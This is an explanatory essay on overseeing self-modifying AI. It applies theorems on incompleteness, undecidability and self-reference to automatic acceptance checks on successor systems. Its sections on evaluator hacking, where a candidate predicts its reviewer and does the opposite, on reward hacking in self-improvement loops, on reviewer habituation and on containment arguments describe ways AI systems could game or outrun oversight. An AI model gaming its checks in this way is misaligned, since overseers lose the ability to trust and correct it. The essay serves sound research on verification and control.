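# Self-modifying AI, transparency to overseers, and the limits of proof and self-reference

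## Self-modification, three kinds of transparency, and the theorems about proof and self-reference

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, weights or design, or builds the system that replaces it. The system that exists after a change is called the successor, whether it differs from the old version by one line or shares nothing with it. The idea of self-modification is about as old as the computer. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one.

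An overseer, which may be a person, an institution or a separate program, has to decide whether a proposed successor is acceptable. The procedure it uses to approve or reject the successor is called an acceptance check. The overseer faces two separate problems. First, theorems that logicians proved between 1931 and 1955 limit what a formal theory can prove about itself and what a program can decide about other programs. Second, people may be unable to follow how the new version reasons, even when they have a proof that it behaves well. The word "transparency" covers both problems, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about the first for a result about the second.

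### From edited prompts to a designed successor

The shallowest kind of self-modification is an agent editing its own prompts and tools. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by running code, and its prompts are the written instructions the model reads first. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists several such systems, including Reflexion, which criticises its own attempts in writing, and SkillRL, which builds a library of reusable skills. An overseer can see what changed by opening the edited files.

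Deeper changes alter the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. The GENOME system uses a kind of artificial evolution to change a small add-on set of weights, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. An overseer who compares the old and new weights can see exactly which ones changed, but learns almost nothing about how the model will behave differently.

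In the most extreme form of self-modification, which Yampolskiy (2015) describes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a system has enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. Most of the source code may change from one generation to the next, and Yampolskiy points out that it becomes unclear what "self" refers to. It may be more accurate to say that the system builds a different system to pursue the same goals. Yampolskiy calls the process direct if the system is responsible for all of its own modifications, and indirect if human scientists share in the redesign.

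Zhang and colleagues use a different ordering. They put the scaffolding code, the program that surrounds a model and controls when it is called, at the deepest of their four layers, below the weights. That makes sense if depth means closeness to the mechanism that improves the system. But if depth means how little of the old system an overseer can still recognise, rewriting the scaffolding code is a shallower change than retraining the weights, because the code is still text that an overseer can read.

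Yampolskiy also uses "self-modification" more narrowly, for changes that bring no improvement, such as a computer virus rewriting its code to escape detection. The wider usage suits oversight better, since an overseer usually has to judge a change before anyone knows whether it is an improvement. Programming-language researchers have met the same difficulty with reflection, a system's ability to inspect and modify itself. Amin observes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that reflection has been hard to reason about before a program runs, because the program's meaning can change while it is running.

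### Verifiability, legibility and traceability

A system is verifiable if someone can prove or check that it has a stated property. The precise statement of that property is called the specification, and a system is verifiable only relative to a specification. A system is legible if a person can follow how it reaches its decisions. It is traceable if there is a trustworthy record of what changed, when, and why.

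Suppose an agent replaces its own planning module and attaches a proof, forty million lines long, that the new module never sends data outside a certain network. A small program checks the proof line by line and accepts it, so the module is verifiable with respect to that property. The module is not legible, because nobody can read forty million lines and nobody understands how it chooses its plans. If the agent also kept no log, nobody can establish which version the module replaced, when the switch took place, or why the agent wanted it, since the checker's result concerns only the module as it stands.

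It is just as easy to find other cases where a system has one kind of transparency without another. A signed log of every weight update makes a model traceable but doesn't make its reasoning any clearer. A ten-line script may be perfectly legible even if nobody has written down what it is supposed to do, let alone proved that it does it.

The classical theorems are almost entirely about verifiability. Gödel's, Tarski's and Löb's theorems concern what a formal theory can prove or define. The halting problem, Rice's theorem and Kleene's recursion theorem concern programs, and what one program can decide about another.

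### What a theory can prove or define

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is what remains without induction. F ⊢ A means that the theory F has a proof of the sentence A, and F ⊬ A means that it has none. F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, complete if it proves either A or the negation of A for every sentence A in its language, and sound if it proves only true sentences.

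Kurt Gödel made self-reference possible in arithmetic by assigning a number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. If ⌜A⌝ is the number of A, then "A has a proof in F" becomes an arithmetical formula, Prov(⌜A⌝). For any formula P(x), one can then mechanically construct a sentence D such that F ⊢ D ↔ P(⌜D⌝). Logicians often describe D as a sentence that ascribes P to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* recommends some caution with this description, because the construction guarantees only that D and P(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

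Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, has three hypotheses: F is consistent, a machine can recognise its axioms, and F contains Q (or can translate Q into its own vocabulary, as set theory can). Then F is incomplete. In symbols, there is a sentence R with

F ⊬ R and F ⊬ ¬R.

Gödel's original sentence G satisfies F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If F proved G, then F would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), because F can confirm any actual proof by calculation. So F would prove both G and ¬G, making it inconsistent. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that ¬G is unprovable. Rosser removed the need for this stronger assumption by using a different sentence.

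Goodstein's theorem, which states that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero, is a concrete case. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. The example shows that unprovability is relative to a theory, and that the common reading of Gödel as having found truths nobody can ever prove is mistaken. A sentence that F cannot prove is trivially provable in the theory that adds it as an axiom. But adding axioms this way never makes the theory complete, because each enlarged theory has unprovable sentences of its own, as long as a machine can still recognise its axioms. Gödel's theorem also needs its hypothesis about arithmetic, since the theory of addition without multiplication is complete, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers.

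The second incompleteness theorem needs a little more arithmetic than Q. It also needs Prov to express provability in the normal way, which logicians spell out in three derivability conditions:

- if F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝);
- F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝);
- F ⊢ Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).

Let Con(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses that F is consistent. If F is consistent and a machine can recognise its axioms, then F cannot prove its own consistency:

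F ⊬ Con(F).

This is because F can reproduce the first half of the argument about G, so F ⊢ Con(F) → G. A proof of Con(F) in F would then give a proof of G in F, and there is none. PA, for instance, cannot prove Con(PA), although Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) in 1936 by adding induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent. The lack of such a proof is therefore no reason to doubt the consistency of arithmetic, although people sometimes treat it as one. The theorem does need its condition on Prov. Rosser's variant of the provability formula picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one whenever F is consistent, yet F can prove the "consistency" statement written with Rosser's formula.

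Consistency is a weak virtue, since a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods. An overseer would prefer soundness, and here Alfred Tarski's theorem gets in the way. Let F be a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic. Then no formula Tr(x) in the language of F defines truth for that language, in the sense that

F ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, for every sentence A of the language.

With such a formula one could construct a sentence L for which F ⊢ L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), the formal version of the liar paradox, and F would be inconsistent. So a formula of arithmetic can express "x is the number of a sentence provable in PA" but not "x is the number of a true sentence of arithmetic". The theorem rules out only defining truth for a language within that same language. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, as set theory does for arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't show that mathematical truth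 is indefinable or mystical.

Without a truth formula, F has no single sentence that expresses "everything provable in F is true". The nearest substitute is an infinite list with one entry for each sentence A, namely Prov(⌜A⌝) → A. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 settles which entries F can prove. Assume that a machine can recognise the axioms of F, that F has enough arithmetic, and that Prov meets the derivability conditions. Then F can prove that a proof of A would make A true only in those cases where F can already prove A:

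F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A if and only if F ⊢ A.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the difficult direction in the notation of provability logic as □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".

This follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → A but F ⊬ A. Since F does not prove A, adding ¬A to F as an axiom gives a consistent theory. From ¬A, this enlarged theory derives ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), the statement that F does not prove A, which amounts to the enlarged theory's own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, because a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

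Goodstein's theorem shows how odd the result is. PA cannot prove even the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true", because it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. A theory can prove such a conditional for each sentence that it proves, but it lacks a general guarantee, given in advance, that whatever it proves is true. A system that reasons in F would ideally have this guarantee before handing control to a successor that also reasons in F. Demski and Garrabrant call its absence the Löbian obstacle.

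None of these results gives a human overseer an advantage over a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people do have one, because for any consistent machine there is a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove but a person can see to be true. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the person can see only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person would need a reliable way to tell which machines are consistent, and people have none.

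The theorems also don't apply to a language model simply because it runs on a computer. A model is not a set of axioms, and its outputs are not theorems, so "consistent" has no exact meaning for it. According to *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, the incompleteness results concern a learned system only so far as it operates as a theorem prover. That seems right, so the theorems constrain people's or machines' proofs about a model much more directly than they constrain the model itself.

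### What a program can decide

"Undecidable" has two meanings in this literature. A sentence is undecidable in F if F neither proves nor refutes it. A problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, is undecidable if no program answers every question in the family correctly. If a formal theory is complete, a program can decide whether any sentence is a theorem by listing all proofs until the sentence or its negation appears. Every consistent formal theory that contains Q is undecidable in the second sense, so every such theory is also incomplete, which means it has sentences that are undecidable in the first sense.

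In the theorems about programs, each program in some general-purpose language has its own number, and run(p, x) is the output of program p on input x. If p never stops on x, run(p, x) is undefined. The symbol ≃ between two expressions means that both are undefined or both have the same value. A function is total computable if some program computes it and stops on every input. These theorems assume a language as powerful as Turing's idealised machines, with no fixed limit on time or memory, but they assume nothing about axioms or consistency.

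Turing's result on the halting problem is that no program can take an arbitrary program and input and always correctly answer whether the program will stop. In symbols, no total computable function h satisfies

h(p, x) = 1 if run(p, x) is defined, and h(p, x) = 0 if it is undefined.

If such an h existed, we could write a program d that, on input x, computes h(x, x), stops if the answer is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. Suppose d runs on its own number. If it stops, then h(d, d) = 0, so it does not stop. If it does not stop, then h(d, d) = 1, so it does.

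A halting decider would be very useful in mathematics. A program that tries whole numbers in an equation such as x² + y² = 3 until some fit will halt only if the equation has a solution, so we could use the decider to find out whether it has one. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not show, as many people think, that there are particular programs whose halting nobody can determine. For any one program, either a procedure that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "doesn't halt" is correct, and programmers routinely prove that particular loops terminate.

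Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 from halting to nearly everything one might want to know about behaviour. His theorem concerns sets of programs. Call a set I behavioural if it never separates two programs that compute the same function: whenever p is in I and run(p, x) ≃ run(q, x) for all x, q is in I as well. If some program is in I and some program is outside it, then no program decides membership in I. In symbols, where ℕ is the set of all program numbers,

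if I is behavioural and ∅ ≠ I ≠ ℕ, then no total computable function c has c(p) = 1 for p in I and c(p) = 0 for p outside I.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses addition as an example. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program adds correctly. Given any program a and input i, we can build a new program that runs a on i, discards the result, and then adds its own two inputs. The new program adds correctly if and only if a stops on i. A tool that recognised correct adders would therefore solve the halting problem, and the same argument works for any other behaviour.

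Rice's theorem allows some automatic checks of software, although engineers and their critics both tend to overstate it as ruling out all of them. It does not apply to properties of the program text, such as whether the program contains a certain command, because two programs that compute the same function can differ in their text. It also does not rule out a check that works on a restricted class of programs, or one that sometimes answers "don't know".

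Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, is the odd one out, because it guarantees that something exists. Let f be any total computable function, and think of it as a procedure that rewrites programs. Then some program behaves exactly the same before and after the rewriting. In symbols, there is a number e such that

run(e, x) ≃ run(f(e), x) for every input x.

An equivalent form of the theorem is that, for any program p that takes two inputs, n and x, there is a program e that behaves on x as p does when n is e's own number. A program can therefore include the step "obtain my own source code". The simplest example is a program that prints its own text.

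The theorem is also called the fixed point theorem because some program e behaves the same as program f(e). Despite the name, the two programs' texts can differ, so f(e) need not equal e. For example, the procedure that turns program number n into program number n + 1 changes every program's text, but some program still behaves the same as the next one.

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can contain its own description without being larger than itself, so self-modification is not logically ruled out on that ground. Zhang and colleagues connect the theorem with John von Neumann's work of the late 1940s on self-reproducing machines, which consist of a working part and a tape that carries the machine's description. They caution that the existence of self-describing programs does not show that current language models have complete access to their own workings, and they find no evidence that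 any model does. The theorem also implies that a program can refer to a check on itself. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use this, with a close relative of Rice's theorem, in an argument against acceptance checks.

### The Vingean principle

The remaining limit is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and is not a theorem of logic. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person who could predict, unaided, every move Deep Blue would make in any position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. In general, anyone who could predict everything a smarter system would do within some domain would be as capable as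 that system in that domain.

The argument applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a person and a supercomputer can both play perfectly, and each can easily predict the other. It is also possible to be very confident of the result without knowing the moves. The stronger a chess program is, the less its opponents can predict its next move and the surer they can be that it will win.

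A reader commenting on the Arbital page fairly objects that a person with pencil, paper and enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. The principle therefore has to be about limited resources, meaning that nobody can make the predictions unaided in the time available. That version still applies to overseers, since one who could reproduce all of a successor's thinking in advance would have little need of the successor. But it is a looser kind of claim than Gödel's or Turing's, and it rules out only complete prediction, so an amateur can still predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

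A self-modifying agent, or its overseer, therefore has to approve the design of a smarter successor without knowing what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe the original agent as having all the power, because it decides which successor to build, but also none, because the successor will be far more intelligent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions under these conditions.

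It has to proceed by way of general properties. Deep Blue's programmers, as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* recounts, did not foresee its games against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible continuations and how it scored the positions it reached, and this justified the belief that it would choose moves that tended to win. In formal work the same idea appears as a rule that a successor's actions may occur only inside quantifiers, the logical words "for every" and "there is". An agent cannot establish "the successor will do b₁, and b₁ is safe". It may be able to establish

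for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe,

and this needs no list of the actions.

The principle therefore rules out foresight, the kind of transparency in which an overseer knows beforehand each thing the system will do. People who ask for a "predictable" AI sometimes seem to want this, but they cannot have it in any rich domain if the system is more capable than they are. The principle does not affect verifiability, because a proof can quantify over all the system's actions without predicting each one. It also does not affect traceability, because a record of past changes requires no forecast.

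Legibility is less secure. Following a line of reasoning is usually easier than inventing it, and a chess player who would never have found a grandmaster's move can often see the point once somebody explains it. So someone may understand a choice they could not have predicted. But they may also fail to understand it because they lack the relevant background knowledge. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. They can see every part of the design but do not know the physical laws that make it work, and might not recognise it as a way to cool a room even after being told.

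## Why no automatic check on updates can be both always safe and never too strict

Developers of self-modifying agents often use an automatic acceptance check, such as a suite of tests, a reward model (a model trained to score behaviour) or a second language model as reviewer. The check has to finish and return yes or no, but whether a successor is better depends on everything it will do, possibly over an unlimited time. Moser and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this mismatch and proved that it has no general solution.

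### Agents as programs

In the model, an agent's weights and code together form a program, p, and a proposed successor is another program, q. Each program has a true score, J(p), for how good it is, which depends only on its behaviour. There may be no program that computes J.

The acceptance check is a program V that takes p and q, always stops, and outputs 1 to accept the update or 0 to reject it. It is sound if it never accepts a bad update and complete if it never rejects a good one. In symbols, for all p and q:

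- soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p);
- completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

The theorem is that no automatic check on updates is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, because a check can be sound by rejecting every update or complete by accepting every one.

### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

The proof uses a very simple score. Let J(p) = 1 if p stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and let J(p) = 0 otherwise. We can think of this as a single task whose right answer is 1. Now let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. A successor then improves on p exactly when it gets the task right.

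Now suppose that somebody offers a check V that is both sound and complete. We write a program q that does the following on input 0:

1. obtain its own number, q, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows;
2. compute V(p, q);
3. output 0 if the result is 1, and output 1 if the result is 0.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so V is not complete.

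V is an ordinary program, so q can compute V's verdict by running a copy of it, whether or not anyone installs q. The proof also requires V to stop on every pair of programs. If V ran forever on p and q, step 2 would never finish and q would output nothing, so V would have made no mistake, but a check that never answers is no use to an overseer.

A sound check can fail only by rejecting q when q is good. Anyone who knows that V is sound can therefore work out that q is an improvement, much as someone who knows that a theory is consistent can see that its Gödel sentence is true. They could add a line to V that accepts q, but the amended check is a different program, and the same construction gives a new candidate that defeats it. No finite number of such repairs can make a sound check complete, so every sound check misses infinitely many improvements.

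Moser and colleagues show that the argument extends from a single task to any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that some program scores higher than another. Such scores include success rates on a benchmark and expected reward in a simulated environment. The candidate imitates the worse program if V accepts the candidate and the better one if V rejects it. Requiring only that the successor be no worse than p doesn't help, since we can let p be the better program and use the same candidate.

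### What this adds to Rice's theorem

For a check that judges one update at a time, the result is very close to Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no program can decide it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no new techniques. They say their proof builds an explicit candidate, whereas Rice's theorem only rules out a decider. That is true of the theorem's statement, but one standard proof of it uses Kleene's theorem to build much the same program. The more substantial additions are an extension to searching for updates and an account of which limits restore the guarantees. The main theorems also have proofs in Lean, which a computer can check.

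They describe the candidate as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the check instead of doing the job well. A real agent could learn to predict its reviewer by asking the reviewer questions while drafting, noticing which earlier proposals passed, or reading its comments.

But I expect most overseers to care about bad updates that get accepted, whereas the candidate is a good update that a sound check rejects.

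The comparison is therefore only approximate. The theorem does not rule out a check that accepts no bad updates and rejects only good ones that nobody would propose. How restrictive a sound check is in practice depends on how many ordinary improvements it rejects, and we cannot work out that number from a worst-case theorem.

### Searching for one good update

An overseer could require a search procedure only to find a good update whenever one exists, not to judge every proposal correctly. Rice's theorem does not cover this easier task.

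In the model, a generator is a program e that produces a list of proposals for replacing p. The search procedure S receives p and e, so it can read the generator's code. S always stops and returns either a proposal from the list or "none found". Soundness now means that any proposal S returns is an improvement. Weak completeness means that S returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

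To defeat S, we write a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all p itself. On input 0, q computes S(p, e), outputs 0 if the answer is q, and outputs 1 otherwise. Kleene's theorem lets us build the generator's own number e into q. S then has three options, and all of them are wrong:

- if S returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement;
- if S returns p, it has returned a program that is no better than itself;
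- if S answers "none found", then q outputs 1, so the list did contain an improvement.

Dividing the work among several agents, with one proposing updates and another reviewing them, makes no difference, because a single program can simulate the whole group. The construction fails if the generator cannot query, observe or predict the reviewer. Moser and colleagues regard this as a strong restriction, since even a plain record of acceptances and rejections gives the generator information about the reviewer.

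### Randomness, secrecy and memory

The candidate works by predicting the verdict. Coin tosses can hide a particular verdict from a proposer, but they don't let a check decide anything that an ordinary program cannot. Suppose that V tosses coins and has to be right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs. If it tosses ten coins, there are only 1,024 possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program can run V on all of them and accept if at least half end in acceptance. That program would be sound and complete without using chance, which the theorem has already ruled out. The same reasoning covers any check that stops on every sequence of tosses.

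An overseer might instead accept a few mistakes, as long as they are rare among the updates that actually turn up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines this for checks that work as classifiers, sorting updates by features that good and bad ones partly share. Let δₙ be the chance of accepting a bad update in round n, and let tₙ be the chance of accepting a good one. The overseer wants the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that total risk stays bounded, and the tₙ to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never dries up. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, then

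tₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

for constants C and β that make the sum of the tₙ finite too. Over a million rounds with a total risk of 1, such a classifier gains at most about 87 good updates, compared with about 500,000 for a check that verifies updates instead of classifying them. The result has a gap, because a risk that shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln² n), may allow both sums to behave as the overseer wants. It also has nothing to do with self-reference, since the trouble comes from good and bad updates looking alike.

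Keeping the check secret can help against a particular proposer by making the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents still write their own tests for debugging, but a fixed scoring program decides whether an update goes through by comparing the old and new versions on hidden test cases. The protection may weaken with use, because each verdict reveals a little about the hidden cases. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that using a hidden audit on many proposals requires a separate argument that its results remain valid.

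Letting the check remember earlier proposals doesn't help, for a simpler reason. Its verdicts may change as its memory changes, but at any moment it is an ordinary check with fixed memory contents. There is therefore always some candidate update that it gets wrong, though the candidate may differ from one memory state to the next.

### Asking a person

A check that consults a person is not a program, so the theorems do not cover it. Moser and colleagues draw the lesson for designers that the theorems limit what automation alone can guarantee but still allow decisions that rest on something outside the automated process.

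Even if the theorem doesn't apply to people, that is no evidence that people do better. To supply both guarantees, a reviewer would have to be right about every possible program. Lucas's argument would leave that possibility open, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that it has met numerous objections. If Lucas is wrong, and some program could in principle reproduce the reviewer's verdicts, then the reviewer and the software together behave like another V, and the theorem applies to the pair even if nobody ever writes that program.

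Even a perfect reviewer would help only if the candidates could not get its answers. In 1939 Turing described machines that can query an outside source, which he called an oracle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many proofs of non-computability also apply to such machines. With an oracle that answered every halting question correctly, a check could score ordinary programs without error on the one-task example. But a candidate that could consult the same oracle could work out the check's verdict and do the reverse.

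Actual reviewers are far from perfect, and some evidence suggests that they get less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the study did not directly measure code quality, and the agents may have earned some of the extra trust.

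Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans, which suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. In a controlled experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the gap may be smaller in real work. An overseer who examines a few successors at length is in a better position than one who clicks through hundreds of prompts, but neither comes close to being always safe and never too strict.

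### Exhaustive testing within limits

The guarantees do come back if the overseer limits how long everything may run. Let T be a number of steps, and define the time-limited score J_T(p) as 1 if p stops on input 0 within T steps and outputs 1, and as 0 otherwise. A computer can always find this score by running p for T steps and then cutting it off. The overseer also fixes the number of proposals, B, and the time the generator may spend on each one. The search is then straightforward:

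1. run p for up to T steps and note its score;
2. ask the generator for each of the first B proposals, skipping any that it fails to produce in time;
3. run each proposal for up to T steps, and return the first one that scores higher than p;
4. if none scores higher, answer "none found".

This search always stops. Any program it returns has a higher time-limited score than p, and if the generator produces all B proposals in time, the search finds such a program whenever the proposals include one. The limits can grow with the size of the programs, as long as the check can calculate them before it starts testing.

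Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that act in an environment, under fairly strict conditions. The extension requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of moves, a time limit on each move, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. With four possible observations and ten moves, for example, there are at most 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes for a given agent, and a computer can calculate the expected reward exactly. If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether one is strictly larger than another. A cautious check could then accept an update only when the gap exceeds a known margin.

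The positive result is almost true by definition, since the check measures the time-limited score J_T and the guarantee is about J_T. It is more useful for showing where the impossibility came from. The troublesome candidate q runs a copy of the check on itself and then does the opposite of the copy's result. But the time-limited check must run q for T steps before rejecting it as too slow, so the copy inside q needs more than T steps. q therefore doesn't answer in time, so its J_T is 0 and the check is correct, by that score, to reject it.

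A shortcut would not help q. If q could predict the check's verdict and do the reverse within T steps, the check would base its verdict on that reversed behaviour, so the prediction would be wrong. But if q keeps running after the cutoff, its copy of the check eventually finishes and returns a rejection, and q outputs 1. Its true score is therefore 1, and the check has rejected a real improvement. The original theorem still holds for the true score, and the guarantees hold only for a different score.

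### Ten tasks and five rounds

The difference between the two scores can build up over repeated updates. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score counts the tasks that an agent eventually gets right, and the measured score counts those it gets right within T steps. The original agent, p₀, gets all ten right but takes slightly more than T steps on each, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0.

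Each update makes the agent solve one task quickly and fail another, when it used to solve both slowly. The check registers the gain but not the loss, because it had already counted the slow answer to the second task as a failure.

| Version | Right in time (measured score) | Right but too late | Wrong | Right in all (true score) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
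| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The check accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by the measured score, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start.

No program in this chain refers to the check or tries to deceive it. A check can fail through self-reference only if a candidate can compute the check's verdict on it, and a time limit prevents that. A check can also fail just because it doesn't measure part of the true score, and here the time limit is what leaves that part unmeasured. A benchmark that leaves out some of the tasks people care about could fail in the same way, however long it lets the agent run.

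The chain shows that drift is possible, not that it is common. A real experiment with a fixed budget, reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), turned out much better. Over eight days, a loop proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven. It graded each version on held-out data that the agent could not see. The final version beat the original on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking (raising the measured result without a real gain) fell from 55% to 32%.

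Progress was uneven, though. On two of the four outside benchmarks, a version from the middle of the run did better than the final one, even though the final one had the higher grade. Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness, because the grade averages over varied tasks. The agent proposing the rewrites stayed the same throughout the run, so the experiment gives little evidence about a proposer that keeps getting better at predicting its check.

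### Re-testing with a larger budget

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the budget for each round fixed, for speed, and occasionally re-testing with a larger one. In the ten-task example, a slightly longer time limit would show that p₀ solves ten tasks and p₅ only five. This remedy depends on traceability as well as extra computing time, because the overseer needs to have kept p₀ to recognize that five out of ten is a loss.

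Nobody has proved that occasional re-testing keeps the loss small. The larger budget is also finite, so slower programs could go through the same chain without the re-test detecting it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the re-testing schedule, and which further restrictions would control it without blocking useful updates. Even frequent re-testing does not limit the damage in the worst case. Suppose the successor to p₀ solves one task quickly and fails the other nine. The measured score rises from 0 to 1, so the check accepts the successor, although the true score falls from 10 to 1 in a single round.

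## How far the impossibility arguments reach

Moser and colleagues limit their theorem to automatic checks that must judge every possible update. Other writers conclude more broadly from similar mathematics that nobody can verify an advanced AI system at all. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfectly aligning AI agents is mathematically impossible. They propose that developers run many agents with different motivations, some misaligned, so that none dominates. If they are right about the mathematics, overseers should stop looking for guarantees and concentrate on limiting damage.

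### Verifiers that nobody has verified

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that verification leads to a regress. A proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it. If a program checked it, somebody has to verify that program, then the program that verified it, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. More checking makes an undetected error less likely but never impossible. Yampolskiy then extends this to AI in a single step, arguing that because an AI system can serve as a verifier, and nobody can fully verify a verifier, nobody can fully verify an AI system.

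The regress is real, but it isn't specific to AI and applies equally to the proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy accepts this, and admits at the end of the paper that his own argument isn't guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". He also accepts that probabilistic methods could give people as much assurance as they are willing to devote resources to. "Unverifiable" in this sense means only that some chance of error remains, which might be one in a billion.

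Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, give the thesis a firmer basis by treating it as a corollary of Rice's theorem, which would hold even if nobody made mistakes. They conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. But they also warn that some impossibility theorems rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They note that one published proof that AI is uncontrollable applies equally well to human beings, and even to an agent trying to control itself.

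### A program that does harm if another program stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument of this type. It describes a hypothetical function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running program R on input D would harm people, and "false" otherwise. The input can be as complex as the state of the world. A containment system would compute Harm before each run and block the run if the answer was "true".

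To show that no program computes Harm, they write a program called HaltHarm. Its input is another program, T, together with an input I for T:

1. run T on I;
2. once T has stopped, run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I. A program that computed Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

Nobody would deliberately build HaltHarm, so the argument needs a link to real systems. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any program on any input, and that its language would include at least one harmful operation. They also reject the usual way to avoid such impossibility results, which is to consider only a restricted class of programs. Formal verification relies on this restriction in areas such as train scheduling, but they argue that a machine meant to help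 with epidemics or poverty would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input.

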